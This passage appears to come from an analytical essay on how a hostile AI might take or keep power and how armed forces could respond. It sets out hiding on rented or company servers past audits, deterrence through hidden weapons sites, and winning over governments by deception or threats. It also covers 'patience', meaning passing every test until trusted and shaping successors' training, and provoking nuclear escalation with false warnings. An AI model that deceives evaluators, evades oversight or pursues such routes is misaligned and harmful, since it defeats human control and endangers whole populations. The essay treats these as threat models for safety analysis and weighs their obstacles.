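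**Hiding** requires computing power, money and secrecy more than military skill. An AI could rent servers through human allies, or run on a company's machines while appearing to do the company's work. It would have to stay undetected through audits, electricity bills and visits from technicians. Running many copies would add to the risk, since the most careless one may expose the rest. Until somebody found the servers, finding them would be up to security staff, banks and police, and even an intact army would contribute very little.

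**Deterrence** would be far easier than disabling every force against the AI, because it would only require some of the AI's own weapons to survive an attack. Karnofsky imagines an AI headquarters with enough destructive potential that governments hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. If the AI kept weapons at six hidden sites, and each had an independent 40 percent chance of escaping discovery, at least one would survive about 95 percent of the time. Nuclear states now get the same advantage from their submarines.

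The AI would have to secretly build or acquire weapons that could deter an attack, then convince governments that it had them. Even then, the threat might not work. Governments tolerate hostile neighbours partly because they expect them to stay where they are. A government that expected the AI to grow until it controlled everything might prefer to attack early and accept terrible losses, so military force would matter most before the AI's deterrent was ready.

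Human allies could supply what software lacks, including land, legal ownership and soldiers. Karnofsky suggests that an AI might win them over by deception, threats or real promises, and that it might strike a deal with a government to defend its territory. If that government had nuclear weapons, any state that attacked would risk nuclear retaliation. The AI's problem would then be largely political. It would have to offer something the government badly wanted and persuade officials to trust it more than they trusted their foreign counterparts. Those officials might later change their minds, and they would control the buildings that housed its servers.

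An alliance would also turn the conflict into an ordinary confrontation between states, where armies matter a great deal. Other governments could blockade the AI's host country, threaten it or offer it a better deal. Conventional forces might even matter more than in a cyberattack scenario, because they would have a country to target.

**Patience** needs the least fighting. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded after he had joined Anthropic, Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for a hostile AI might be to "do absolutely nothing". It would be helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, until it wrote nearly all the code and everyone trusted it. In that scenario, he says, "things are over before they start". The interview also lists cyberattacks and persuasion among overrated AI risks and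 treats AI that does AI research as the main worry.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. Companies now replace their best models within months, so a model that waited might be retired before it could act. It would have to expect its successors to share its goals, or find a way to influence their training. It would also have to behave perfectly in every test for years, without knowing which situations were tests. Karnofsky's point about detection is still strong, since a model that never misbehaves leaves no convincing evidence against it.

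He also thinks many of the obstacles would lie in coordination between AIs at different companies. If almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons, he believes people would be in great trouble. If only some were, the others could help catch them. Soldiers would have the least influence on this route, because the military would have adopted the AI along with everyone else. Its ability to respond would depend on how much of the force could still act without AI. A few units with paper maps, their own radios and orders from officers they knew could still seize a data centre in their own country, if someone recognised the need.

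A hostile AI might try to **set states against each other**, using their armies instead of stopping them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, describe six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. The AI might try to cause such an escalation with a false warning or an attack that seemed to come from a rival. To succeed, it would have to keep its false evidence consistent across sources that governments check against each other, and predict how frightened leaders would behave.

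RAND researchers who studied how AI could cause a major war concluded that it probably won't do so directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements also restrain them. Those restraints developed against accidents and rivals, though, and may work less well against an AI deliberately trying to defeat them. An AI that started a war would also have little control over it. Even if its own servers survived, several countries would be left with mobilised armies, and any of those countries might later work out that the AI had started the war.
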